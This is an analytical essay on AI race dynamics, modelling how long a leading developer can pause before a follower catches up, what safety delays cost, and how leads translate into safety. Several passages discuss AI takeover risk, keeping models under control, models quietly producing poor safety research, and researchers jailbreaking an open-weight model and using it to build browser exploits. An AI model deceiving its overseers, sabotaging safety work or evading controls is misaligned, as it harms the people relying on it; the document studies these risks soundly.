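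The chip learning curve, which protects whoever starts first, fits AI poorly. An AI developer trains a model once and can then copy it almost for free. The training cost in the table falls over time as researchers find better methods, even for a follower that has sold nothing. Serving many customers still brings in revenue and feedback, but that is a weaker barrier than a chipmaker's years of production experience.

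In memory chips, a change of generation often gave a follower the chance to take first place. In AI, such changes have helped some followers and hurt others. Among closed companies, Anthropic never competed for the top scores on reasoning tests but took the lead once coding agents became the main product, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open-weight developers lost ground when reasoning models arrived.

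Capital equipment is a lower barrier in AI than in chipmaking because a follower can rent it. A new fab costs about $20 billion, while a developer can rent chips for a few months at perhaps a hundredth of that price. But the rented chips come from fabs, so the slower pace of chipmaking indirectly limits a country that cannot make or buy enough of them. *2028* cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's output will equal only 4% of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Its shortage of computing power could therefore last much longer than any secret about algorithms.

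AI followers trail by months, while chipmakers mostly took years to catch up, but AI products also change much faster. Samsung's four-year lag in 1983 was a little more than one generation of memory. OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, so a follower four months behind has missed two or three releases. Each release is a smaller step than a chip generation, but a lag of a few months in AI doesn't necessarily mean the follower is technically closer than Samsung was.

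Someone who steals a leader's model weights gains the leader's current capability as soon as they have enough chips to run the model, however far behind they were. They still don't know how to train the next model, so they may fall behind again if their own research is weak. Chipmaking has no equivalent, because a rival can't duplicate a fab by stealing a file.

Openly published weights have a similar effect among followers. If an open-weight developer quits, others can still build on its last model, whereas GlobalFoundries' rivals had one fewer competitor when it gave up on 7 nanometres. Any developer can start from the best open-weight model, so the fastest follower matters even more to an AI leader than it did to a chipmaker.

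## How long a leader can pause before it is overtaken

The follower in the opening timeline was six months behind but needed twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan derives this from an equation for the follower's progress, which also gives the slowest speed at which a leader can move and stay ahead.

### The catch-up formula

In the simplest version, the follower's progress each month is

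a + δG

where a is the follower's own research, G is the gap, and δ is the diffusion rate, the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Own research adds the same amount every month, while diffusion fades as the gap closes.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. If it starts at G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

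Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) ÷ δ

In the opening timeline, a was 0.4 points a month, G₀ was 12 points and δ was about 0.133. Diffusion supplied 1.6 of the follower's 2 points a month at the start, or 80%. The ratio δG₀/a is 4, so the follower catches up after ln(1 + 4)/0.133, or about 12 months.

The follower was keeping pace before the halt, so its lag was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀), or 12 ÷ 2 = 6 months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag removes the capability scale altogether. If s is the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion just before the halt, then

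catch-up time = lag × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ s

The table applies the formula to five followers that all start six months and 12 points behind.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Gap after 3 months (points) | Gap after 6 months (points) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 3.7 | 12.1 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 4.1 | 15.4 |

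A leader would struggle to tell most of these followers apart by their scores. Three months into the halt, the 40% and 80% followers are only half a point apart, while the uncertainty around a score on Epoch AI's index is several points wide. A leader that planned on twelve months but faced the 40% follower would lose its lead more than four months early, with little warning.

At an 80% share, catch-up time is about twice the lag. The three-month lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model in December would mean a catch-up time of about six months, and the eight-month lag in the US Commerce Department's analysis would mean about sixteen.

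These times assume that every developer the follower learns from stops at the same time. If one company paused alone, the follower would keep learning from the others. The company's nearest closed rival would also keep going, and the runner-up has recently trailed by three months at most.

### Why the cause of a narrower lag matters

If the lag falls from six months to three while both sides still advance at 2 points a month, the constant-speed formula gives very different catch-up times depending on what shortened the lag.

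| Case | Own research (points a month) | Share of the gap closed each month | Gap (points) | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original follower | 0.4 | 13% | 12 | 6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion rate doubles | 0.4 | 27% | 6 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Own research triples | 1.2 | 13% | 6 | 3 | 3.8 |

Doubling diffusion or tripling the follower's own research would cut the lag to the same three months, but the second change would shorten the catch-up time more. If diffusion doubled, the follower would still get 80% of its progress from the leader and would slow down as before when the leader paused, so the catch-up time would halve along with the lag. If the follower's own research tripled, only 40% of its progress would depend on the leader and the rest would continue through the pause, so the catch-up time would fall by more than two-thirds. Better security could recover much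 of the lost time in the first case, but less of it in the second.

Catch-up time can also shrink while the lag stays the same. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If a follower six months behind replaced half of what it gets from diffusion with its own research, its diffusion share would fall from 80% to 40% and its catch-up time from about 12 months to less than 8.

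When the leader speeds up, the time it can pause before being overtaken grows much more than the lag does. Suppose the leader doubles its speed to 4 points a month, perhaps by automating research, while the follower's own research and diffusion rate stay the same. The gap then widens to 27 points, at which diffusion is large enough for the follower to keep pace again. The lag settles at 6.75 months, but catch-up time rises to about 17 months.

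### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's figures of six and twelve months come from AI Futures Project's estimates for the United States and China. The group developed the proposals containing these estimates in about a week, calls the proposals tentative, and gives no calculation for either figure.

Gan worked backwards from the two estimates to find how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, a six-month lag implies a diffusion share of 80%. At the ends of the group's range for the lag, four months implies 94% and eight months implies 58%. The 80% figure isn't evidence that catching up would take a year, because Gan assumed a year to derive it.

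Gan's full simulation drops the assumption of constant speed. In it, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year, and better models make research faster. To match the same lag and catch-up time, the follower has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and start with 81% of its progress coming from diffusion. When Gan lowers that share, catch-up takes 9.1 months at 61% and 7.6 months at 41%, close to what the simple formula gives.

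A follower can catch up in less time than its lag. In one of Gan's variants, the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months because it now has more computing power than the leader had when the leader made the same progress.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that keeps moving at a steady speed v adds v points to the gap each month, while the follower removes a + δG. The gap heads towards the level at which the two are equal:

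G* = (v − a) ÷ δ

A leader stays ahead as long as its speed, v, is at least as high as the speed of the follower's own research, a. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

If the leader in the timeline slowed to half its old speed, it would never lose its lead, but the lead would shrink from 12 points towards 4.5. Its catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 7, so it could not halt for as long later. At a fifth of its old speed, it would only match the follower's own research, and its lead would shrink to almost nothing. If it slowed to a tenth, the follower would pass it after about 16 months, only about four months later than if it had stopped completely.

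In the simulation, a leader uses 50% of its computing power for capability research at full speed, but it can stay ahead using about 0.86%. At the same capability and date, the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match that pace with less than 2% of its usual research computing power. If it cuts capability research to 0.5% of its total computing power, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

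A leader near this minimum has no time left to respond to a surprise. At 0.85%, development that would take 18 months at full speed takes 47 months, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

Computing power also keeps growing during a pause, which speeds up a follower's own research. If both countries stopped capability research, their gap would stay the same, but the longer the pause had lasted, the sooner a follower that secretly resumed would catch up. Gan finds this the main difficulty with agreements to pause. In the simulation, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year of mutual pause and 5.7 after two. For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, the times are 6.0, 3.3 and 1.7 months.

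### How much risk a pause removes

Gan simulates the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in virtually every field. In AI Futures Project's worked example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Gan adds a follower that races in parallel and learns about safety half as fast as the leader, which raises the overall risk to 80%.

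If the leader halts for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety, the risk falls to 29%. The table compares this with other ways of using the lead. In the middle column, all danger ends when the first country finishes, for instance because it can then defend against the other country's AI. In the last column, the follower continues until it finishes too.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Risk if the follower continues |
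|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses 12 months, research computing power goes to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses 12 months, all computing power goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Never pauses, raises safety share from 5% to 25% at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
| Slows throughout, with 5% on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
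| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

Most of the benefit comes from the research done during the pause. When the leader gives the freed computing power to customers instead, the pause lowers the risk by only 9 percentage points. Spending more on safety without any delay lowers it by 23 points, and the leader keeps its full lead.

The 29% figure also assumes the leader pauses for all of its catch-up time. The follower draws level just as the pause ends, and the leader pulls ahead again because it restarts immediately with four times the computing power it had a year earlier. If the leader needed time to restart or left a margin for error, the pause would be shorter and it would learn less.

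The pause lowers the risk far less if the leader cannot neutralize the follower's AI. When the follower continues to the end, a pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the follower doesn't use the leader's safety research. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the same pause would lower the risk from 94% to 62%. If the follower kept its slower safety programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47%. A leader that publishes its safety work may therefore gain more from a pause than one that keeps it secret.

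AI Futures Project would rather limit monthly risk than set fixed shares of computing power, because the limit would slow development most near the end, when models are most dangerous. It also expects time to be more valuable then, since smarter models can help with safety research. In Gan's simulation, such a limit makes the outcome worse than an all-out race, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up with a highly capable model and weaker safety. But Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same protection however capable the models are. If better models make that research much more productive, slowing down late could still be better.

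The starting risk and the speed of development are also uncertain. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* acknowledges evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up capabilities or create severe risks. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months and keeps the 75% figure, racing carries an 87% risk and the best unilateral pause lowers it to 49%. That pause starts almost 15 months into the period instead of at the beginning.

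### How productive the months are

The value of a pause depends most on how much protection a month of safety research provides, and nobody has measured it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central unknown. Gan set the value in the simulations to match another judgment by AI Futures Project, that a system of enforced risk limits could lower the risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan applied that reduction to a 12-month pause, so the model assumes from the start that pausing for a year greatly reduces risk.

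With that value, the formula for safety learning shows how long it takes to halve the danger from a model of given ability.

| Share of computing power on safety | Months to halve the danger | Halvings in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (full speed) | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 55% (pause with safety research) | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2.9 | 4.1 |

A 12-month pause with 55% of computing power devoted to safety would cut the danger to about a ninth of its original level. If safety research were half as productive, all the durations in the table would double, and the same pause would leave about a third of the danger.

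Keeping the monthly risk near 1% is harder. Gan calculates that without new safety knowledge, the risk from the most capable model in the scenario would be about 57 times that limit. The risk would have to be halved about 5.8 times, which would take 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. A leader with 12 months to spare could still stay within the limit, because it can keep learning about safety while it develops the next models. But safety research would have to be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

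### What safety work fits into the time available

*The scramble* is a scenario in which a US president calls an emergency meeting about advanced AI. The president's likely questions include how large the lead over China is and how much time the country needs to gain. AI Futures Project groups the possible answers into four plans. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes who would slow down under each plan. The range for Plan C comes from a separate roadmap by the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen.

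| Plan | Who slows down | Lead or time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | About ten years |
| B | The United States, without a strong agreement | A year or more |
| C | The leading company | 1 to 12 months |
| D | Nobody, though a few employees work on the risks | None set aside |

Marsh considers Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least likely. Under Plan D, safety staff have to work on whatever model exists while the company trains the next one.

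*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, which covers Plan C. They would normally have the company pause only once its models are capable enough to take over AI research, including safety research. The company would then use most of its lead to make those models trustworthy before handing over the work. It would keep some of the lead to give the models time to develop their successors safely.

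The argument for delaying the pause is that better models would speed up safety research. Greenblatt estimates that AI will make safety research about three times as fast, on average, over a period in which its speedup of AI research labour grows from threefold to fifteenfold. At that speed, a six-month pause would produce the same amount of safety research as 18 months at the normal speed. Delaying also depends on keeping less capable models under control until the pause begins, and the company may have to pause earlier if it can't.

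Weak security is another reason to slow down early. According to the roadmap, if China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms, the United States loses very little of its lead by slowing down early. The catch-up formula gives a similar result, since a follower that depends heavily on diffusion slows down when the leader does.

During the pause, researchers would repeatedly test the models and fix the problems they found. They would build deliberately deceptive models to learn how to detect and prevent deception. They would also test whether models do good work on problems where humans cannot easily check the answer. This matters because a model could produce plausible but poor safety research without its developers noticing. A few months may not allow enough rounds of testing, and Greenblatt and Larsen say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

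Some projects do not fit into Plan C. One is whole brain emulation, which would run a human mind on computers so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap's guess, made with very low confidence, is that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget. It describes the project as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

A company could also keep pausing after its rivals overtake it, putting everything into safety research and offering the results to whichever developer is ahead. This removes the time limit, but the new leader might not use the research well, and according to the roadmap, chief executives are unlikely to accept losing their position.

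Plan B gives the United States enough time for something like Gan's 12-month pause. The government would build a lead of at least a year and then use it for safety research done by the most capable models it could still control. It would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, including Chinese ones. Marsh warns that China could respond by escalating, possibly to the point of war.

Plan A would allow researchers to redesign AI instead of only repairing it. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause in the mid-2030s with models about as capable as the best human experts, which they keep in heavily guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes billions of these models working on safety. In the best case, the models would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that researchers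 could prove safe.

Even this plan has a time limit. AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and it estimates that a country secretly using the rest could reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade.

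## What a month of safety delay costs

Some safety work mainly costs money. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, estimates how much rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would add to the cost of training a model. These rules mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested the rules would add 1%. He allowed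 perhaps another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander started from a tenfold American advantage over China in computing power. If training costs 2% more, American companies can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, and at that rate four days of progress would make up the difference.

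Alexander concedes that he could be off by a factor of ten and that ten such burdens could add up. Ten burdens of 10% each would double the cost of training, and offsetting that would take about 4.6 months of algorithmic progress. The $25–75 billion also looks high for a single model, since a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The tests, at $25 million, would add 18% to that. But a company's whole computing bill is a fairer comparison, because it includes experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the tests would cost about 0.25% of that.

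A bigger weakness is that the 1% estimate counts delay as an expense. More money can pay for more testers, but it may not shorten a test that needs three months. The estimate also covers only the American lead over China. A company that waits alone also loses ground to its American rivals, which wouldn't happen under a rule that delayed every American company equally.

### How much of the lead a delay uses up

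Suppose a follower trails the leader by L months. If the leader releases a new model immediately, the model has no equal for L months. If the leader holds it back for d months and the follower keeps to its schedule, that period shrinks by a fraction d/L, to L − d months.

| Follower | Lag (months) | Used up by a one-month delay | Used up by a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 | 33% | 100% |
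| Open-weight average, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| Best open-weight model in hacking (Barry) | 6.5 | 15% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (US Commerce Department) | 8 | 13% | 38% |
| Invented distant follower | 12 | 8% | 25% |

Anthropic had a four-month lead over GLM-5.3 in hacking, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview. About half of that lead had passed by the time it released Fable 5 to the public. It then lost at least two weeks because it took the model offline to comply with a government demand, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. As a result, Fable 5 was on the market for well under two months before GLM-5.3 arrived.

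The formula assumes that the follower's schedule doesn't depend on the leader's release date. But a follower that plans to distill the leader's new model has to wait for its release. If each month of delay set the follower back by half a month, a three-month delay would use up only 1.5 months of a four-month lead, or 38%.

A company with a short lead may still lose less money by waiting than one with a long lead, because a short lead earns a smaller premium. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that small leads make it hard for a company to keep a market advantage at any fixed level of capability. Suppose each month of lead adds $50 million to a company's monthly earnings. With a four-month lead, the company earns an extra $200 million a month, so a three-month delay costs it $600 million, or 75% of the $800 million it could have earned from its lead. With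 a twelve-month lead, it earns an extra $600 million a month, so the same delay costs it $1.8 billion, or 25% of a possible $7.2 billion.

Losing that premium may hurt the company more, though, if it needs the money to pay for research. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) found that GPT-5's four-month life was too short to recover its research and development costs, according to a summary in Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, raises a similar problem for Amodei's view of each model as a separate business that earns back about twice its cost. If open-weight models catch up after six months, the company may never earn that return. A three-month delay would leave it only three months to do so.

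### Falling prices and lost revenue

A company that waits also sells into a market where the same ability costs less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average, which is 47% a quarter or about 19% a month. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. The price of the 16K memory chip fell about 39% in an average year, a drop that takes AI less than two and a half months at its average rate.

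The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops by 66% in a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a company that delays a model's release loses some of that model's most profitable months.

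A 19% fall in price need not cut profit by 19%, because part of the decline comes from models that cost less to run, which lowers the company's own expenses too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open models less of a threat than they appear, because the leaders' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Rivals also can't undercut a model until they can match it. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, adds that some of the decline may reflect subsidies, because AI companies have used investors' money to sell at a loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, or about 13 to 17% a month.

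Delaying a new model would cost Anthropic far less than its revenue over the same period, because most of that revenue would continue as customers kept paying for the existing models. The company would lose only the extra sales the new model would have brought. Anthropic's annualized revenue is more than $65 billion, or about $16 billion over three months and $5.4 billion a month. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a three-month delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, and if by 30%, about $4.9 billion. Anthropic would save the cost of serving those customers, but it would still have to pay for most of its computing power. It could use the spare chips for existing customers or safety research.

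Some commentators think slowing down could help the leaders' businesses. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that the leaders may be sincere in calling for pacing, but that it would also give them time to work through the backlogs that advancing models create. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that spending billions on the biggest and most capable models is the best sales pitch. If they are right, the leaders lose less by waiting than the sales estimates suggest.

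### Why a company refuses a month its industry would accept

A company that slows down also risks losing first place for good. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. A month of delay here means that research slows enough for the company to take a month longer to develop AI that surpasses top human experts.

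Gan measures the benefit as a fall in cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe over the whole period. A 1% benefit means a month of delay lowers this total by 0.01.

If a common rule slowed every company equally, none would lose its place. They would only receive their profits a month later, which costs them 0.25% at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year. They would therefore accept any month that lowered the hazard by at least 0.25%. When companies choose their own speed, the hurdle is

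Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing companies | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate | 0.25% |
| κ | How strongly the contest rewards an early arrival | 0.075 a month |
| π | Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. The companies share the rest of the industry's value equally, whoever wins.

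When three companies are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. A month's delay lowers a company's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, or 5% of its original chance. Since the prize makes up half of the company's expected payoff, this lowers that payoff by 2.5%. Discounting lowers it by another 0.25%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

If the company slows down alone, it makes only its own research safer. Because that research causes a third of the industry's hazard, the company gets a third of the benefit that the same month would bring if all three companies slowed. It breaks even only if that full benefit is three times its 2.75% loss from the delay, or about 8.3%. This hurdle is 33 times the one under a common rule. In general, the company loses r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and the hurdle is N times that loss.

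| Part of the hurdle | Size |
|---|---|
| Discounting, r | 0.25% |
| Counting only a third of the hazard, (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| The contest for the prize, κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total | About 8.3% |

At the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's full-speed scenario, a month of delay by all three companies would have to lower the chance by about two percentage points before any one of them would choose to slow down. Under a common rule, 0.06 of a point would be enough. (The section on whether rivals can agree covers what such a rule could achieve.)

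Gan assumed, rather than observed, that racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability research and finish in 18 months, then fitted κ so that each company would choose that speed. At that speed, a month of delay has a value of 8.3% in the model. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75%, so the rest must come from the contest. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% and fits κ again, the hurdle drops to 1.7%, about seven times the figure for a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed.

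The hurdle rises with the number of competitors. If the prize and κ stay the same, it is 5.0% for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. A lead lowers it slightly. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize under Gan's contest formula. Another month of delay then reduces its expected payoff by about 2.1% instead of 2.5%, and its hurdle is about 7% instead of 8.3%.

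If every company published all its capability research at once, the hurdle would fall to 0.25%, because nobody could get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come after a delay and companies can keep much of their research private.

Gan also leaves out revenue earned before the finish. Including it could raise or lower the hurdle. A company that releases later loses sales, but one that cuts its research has more computing power to sell to customers.

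### When the protection runs out

If a leader holds back a dangerous model for twelve months and an equally capable open-weight model comes out after six, the leader bears the full delay for only six months of protection against misuse.

That protection ended for Mythos Preview's hacking skill with GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They were writing for a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also used GLM-5.3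 to build attacks on Firefox, and the model did not refuse.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why restrictions on a particular ability weaken over time. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest model at any moment, so governments can hope to keep track of them. But matching a given ability gets cheaper, so more people can afford it each year, and stopping them all would take increasingly invasive surveillance. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

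Attacks probably get cheaper too. Each of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks cost $1,000. If that cost fell as fast as the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later.

### How defenders can use the time

Toner proposes using the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. They might help power and water companies improve their security, build better defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as more developers can build it.

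Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to a dangerous ability, or researchers can get better at predicting when it will arrive. Better prediction doesn't reduce the leader's sales. If tests show two months earlier that the ability is coming, defenders gain two months to prepare without any extra delay in release.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, is the clearest example so far. Just Security reports that 11 founding partners and 40 other organizations received access, along with $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Fasano and colleagues say the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla alone fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox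 finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both stronger models and its own improved methods for directing them and filtering their results, so early access explains only part of the increase.

Fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the update. For open-source software, the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, once in 12 hours. Anyone who opened the web page it built would have had a file copied from their computer without clicking anything.

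To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed a separate, unpublished flaw in addition to what it learned from reading the fixes. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The Firefox experiments, including setup, cost more than $100,000. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues warn that they might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

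The bugs Mozilla fixed in April stay fixed, but attackers could have broken into new versions of Firefox months later. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until release and to release them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that can still give attackers more time than GLM-5.3 needed, which was less than two days.

Defenders can also lose part of the buffer if a restriction applies to them. During the government's intervention in June, they had no access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks. The government then let roughly 100 vetted American organizations use it again. SecureWorld argues that the release of GLM-5.2, which it says matched Mythos at finding bugs, undercut the case for the restriction. AISI and CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker than the best closed models at hacking overall, so the restriction may still have kept some abilities from attackers.

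For older and more complicated systems, a few months may not be nearly enough. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic expects securing critical infrastructure to take years. If defenders could secure 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, they would have secured 34% after four months, 47% after six and 72% after twelve. Under these assumptions, a longer lead gives defenders far more protection, but only if they use the time to secure systems.

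Toner doesn't expect adaptation to prevent every disaster. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help if people lost control of AI, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans.

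## Whether a larger lead produces more safety

A long lead gives a developer time for safety work, but the developer can also use that time to build a stronger model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that leaders will choose safety. In the paper's model, cutting safety makes a team faster, and the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

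### How a margin turns into safety

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which reflects its skill and resources. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

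A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which gives it less than a 20% chance of success and an expected value below 0.2. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success that it values at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety to win.

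A more careful leader would lose. At a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, and that is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get from losing. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake it:

s = Δ ÷ e

where Δ is the leader's margin in capability. Once the margin is as large as e, the leader takes full precautions.

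| Leader's margin | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply this relationship to a pledge by every company to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose each company pledges half and considers such a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Losing is then less bad for a company, and enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as enmity of about 0.31. A leader with a margin of 0.2 would raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.64, which would otherwise require a margin of 0.32. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its pledge.

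The model measures a lead in capability and does not include time, so it cannot be used to estimate how many months of lead a developer needs. It also has each team choose its safety level only once, whereas a real leader can take precautions this year and drop them next year when a rival gets close.

### Why knowing rivals' positions can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. In one version nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, everyone knows everyone's. Capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

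| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position gains little by cutting safety slightly, because the cut would change the result only if the race was very close. With two teams and a maximum of 2, the gain is too small to justify any cut. When positions are public, a close follower knows exactly how much safety it must cut to win, and the leader has to cut safety too to stay in front. Leaders with wide margins still take full precautions, but the close races are dangerous enough to raise the average risk.

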